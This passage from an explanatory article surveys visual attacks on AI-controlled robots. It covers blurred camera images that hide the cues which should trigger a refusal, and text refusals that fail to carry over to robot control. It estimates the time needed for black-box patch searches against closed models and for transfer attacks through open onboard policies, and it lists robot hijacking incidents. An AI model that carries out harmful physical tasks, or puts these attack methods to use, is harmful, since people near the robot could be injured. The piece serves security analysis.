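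Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45 per cent of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted 97 to 100 per cent. With replaced images, even Gemini attempted 85 per cent.

These percentages are based on a separate AI model's judgment of whether the robot had attempted the task. Nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures do not measure injuries or accidents. Blur may also make a robot clumsier, so some of the attempts might have failed. The results are not directly comparable with those of texture attacks, which disrupt a harmless task. RoboSpoof began with a harmful instruction and hid the evidence that should have led to a refusal. Someone still has to give that instruction, although a user might do so innocently.

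Poor vision does not explain all the attempts, because the models attempted the task in more than a quarter of trials even with clear images. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) examined the same kind of failure without any visual attack. It tested language models on unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concluded that refusals in text do not carry over to robot control. Developers would still have to solve this problem even if the robot's vision were perfectly robust.

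Blurring a robot's camera requires no model, GPU or queries. An attacker could do it by touching the lens, and dust or steam could have the same effect. Robocurve's researchers therefore recommend safeguards that make a robot stop when it cannot see well enough, even if the user tells it to continue. Such a safeguard might not stop a texture attack, because a mug with an adversarial texture can look sharp in the camera image.

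### Robots that run on closed models

The models Robocurve tested are general-purpose systems that customers use through an interface, without receiving the weights. Such models now control many kinds of robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated robots, a robot arm and a real Unitree Go2.

Researchers have tested optimised visual attacks on closed models, but mainly on older ones. *CHAI* optimised its signs against GPT-4o, and *AdvNav* optimised its noise against a simulated navigation agent that ran on GPT-4V. BT6 and Robocurve tested newer closed models on real robots, but the news reports on those tests describe no optimised pattern. The experiments on robot arms used patches and textures against models with public weights or networks that the researchers had trained themselves. The failure rates in the robot-arm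 experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a robot that runs on GPT-6 or Gemini would respond.

If a robot uses a closed model, an attacker cannot mount a white-box attack unless someone steals the weights, but may be able to buy access to the same model and query it. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model away from the robot and who knows the standing instructions that the robot's maker gave the model. Those instructions may appear in product documents or leak.

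A search for a sign is feasible under these conditions, but a search for a patch would be slow. DURA tests 204,800 candidate patches. If the model takes two seconds per answer and the attacker sends one request at a time, that comes to

204,800 × 2 / 86,400 = 4.7 days

for one image per candidate, or 76 days for 16 images per candidate. The attacker could send many requests at once, but the provider might notice the traffic. A model that replies in words also reveals less per query than one that returns exact joint movements, so the search might need more candidates. The provider may replace the model before the attacker has finished, and a pattern optimised against the old version might not work on the new one.

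An attacker could instead build a pattern on an open model and hope that it transfers. The weak transfer from OpenVLA to π0 suggests this may not work against a closed general-purpose model, which probably has even less in common with OpenVLA. But a robot may use a closed model only for planning and a smaller onboard policy for movement. If that policy comes from a public checkpoint, a white-box attack on it could disrupt the robot's movements even while the planner works normally.

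### Recorded incidents

The known security cases involving robots in use mostly concern software and networks. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a software engineer gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying only to steer his own with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted his security token as proof that he owned all the others, which let him view their live camera feeds.

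Unitree's robots have had more serious flaws. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw that gave an attacker complete control of four models, including the Go2. The researchers who found it said an infected robot could automatically find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, lists further cases, including another Bluetooth takeover of a Unitree humanoid, flaws that let strangers control other people's Shark vacuums, and an open control panel on a military-style robot dog. Makers have fixed some of these flaws but not others.

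Most of these reports describe discoveries by researchers rather than crimes. Neither they nor the attack studies describe anyone using an optimised patch or texture to harm a robot in service.

Easier ways to attack a robot may explain part of this. A Bluetooth flaw gives full control from several metres away and works in any light. The attacker doesn't need a scan, a GPU or an object that the owner might find. Someone who wants to hurt a person or spy on a home would have little reason to optimise an adversarial texture for a mug while such flaws remain open. This could change as makers improve their software. A company can fix a Bluetooth flaw with an update, but making a policy ignore adversarial textures may require retraining. No defence tested so far stops every attack.

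The records may also miss visual attacks. Security researchers number publicly known software flaws in a shared list called CVE, which companies use to track and repair them. The head of VicOne says that no such system exists for flaws in robots' AI models, and that the list contains almost nothing on attacks against sensors. An owner who sees a robot arm miss a mug has little reason to suspect the pattern on the mug. Unless the robot stores its camera images, the evidence may be lost when someone puts the mug away.
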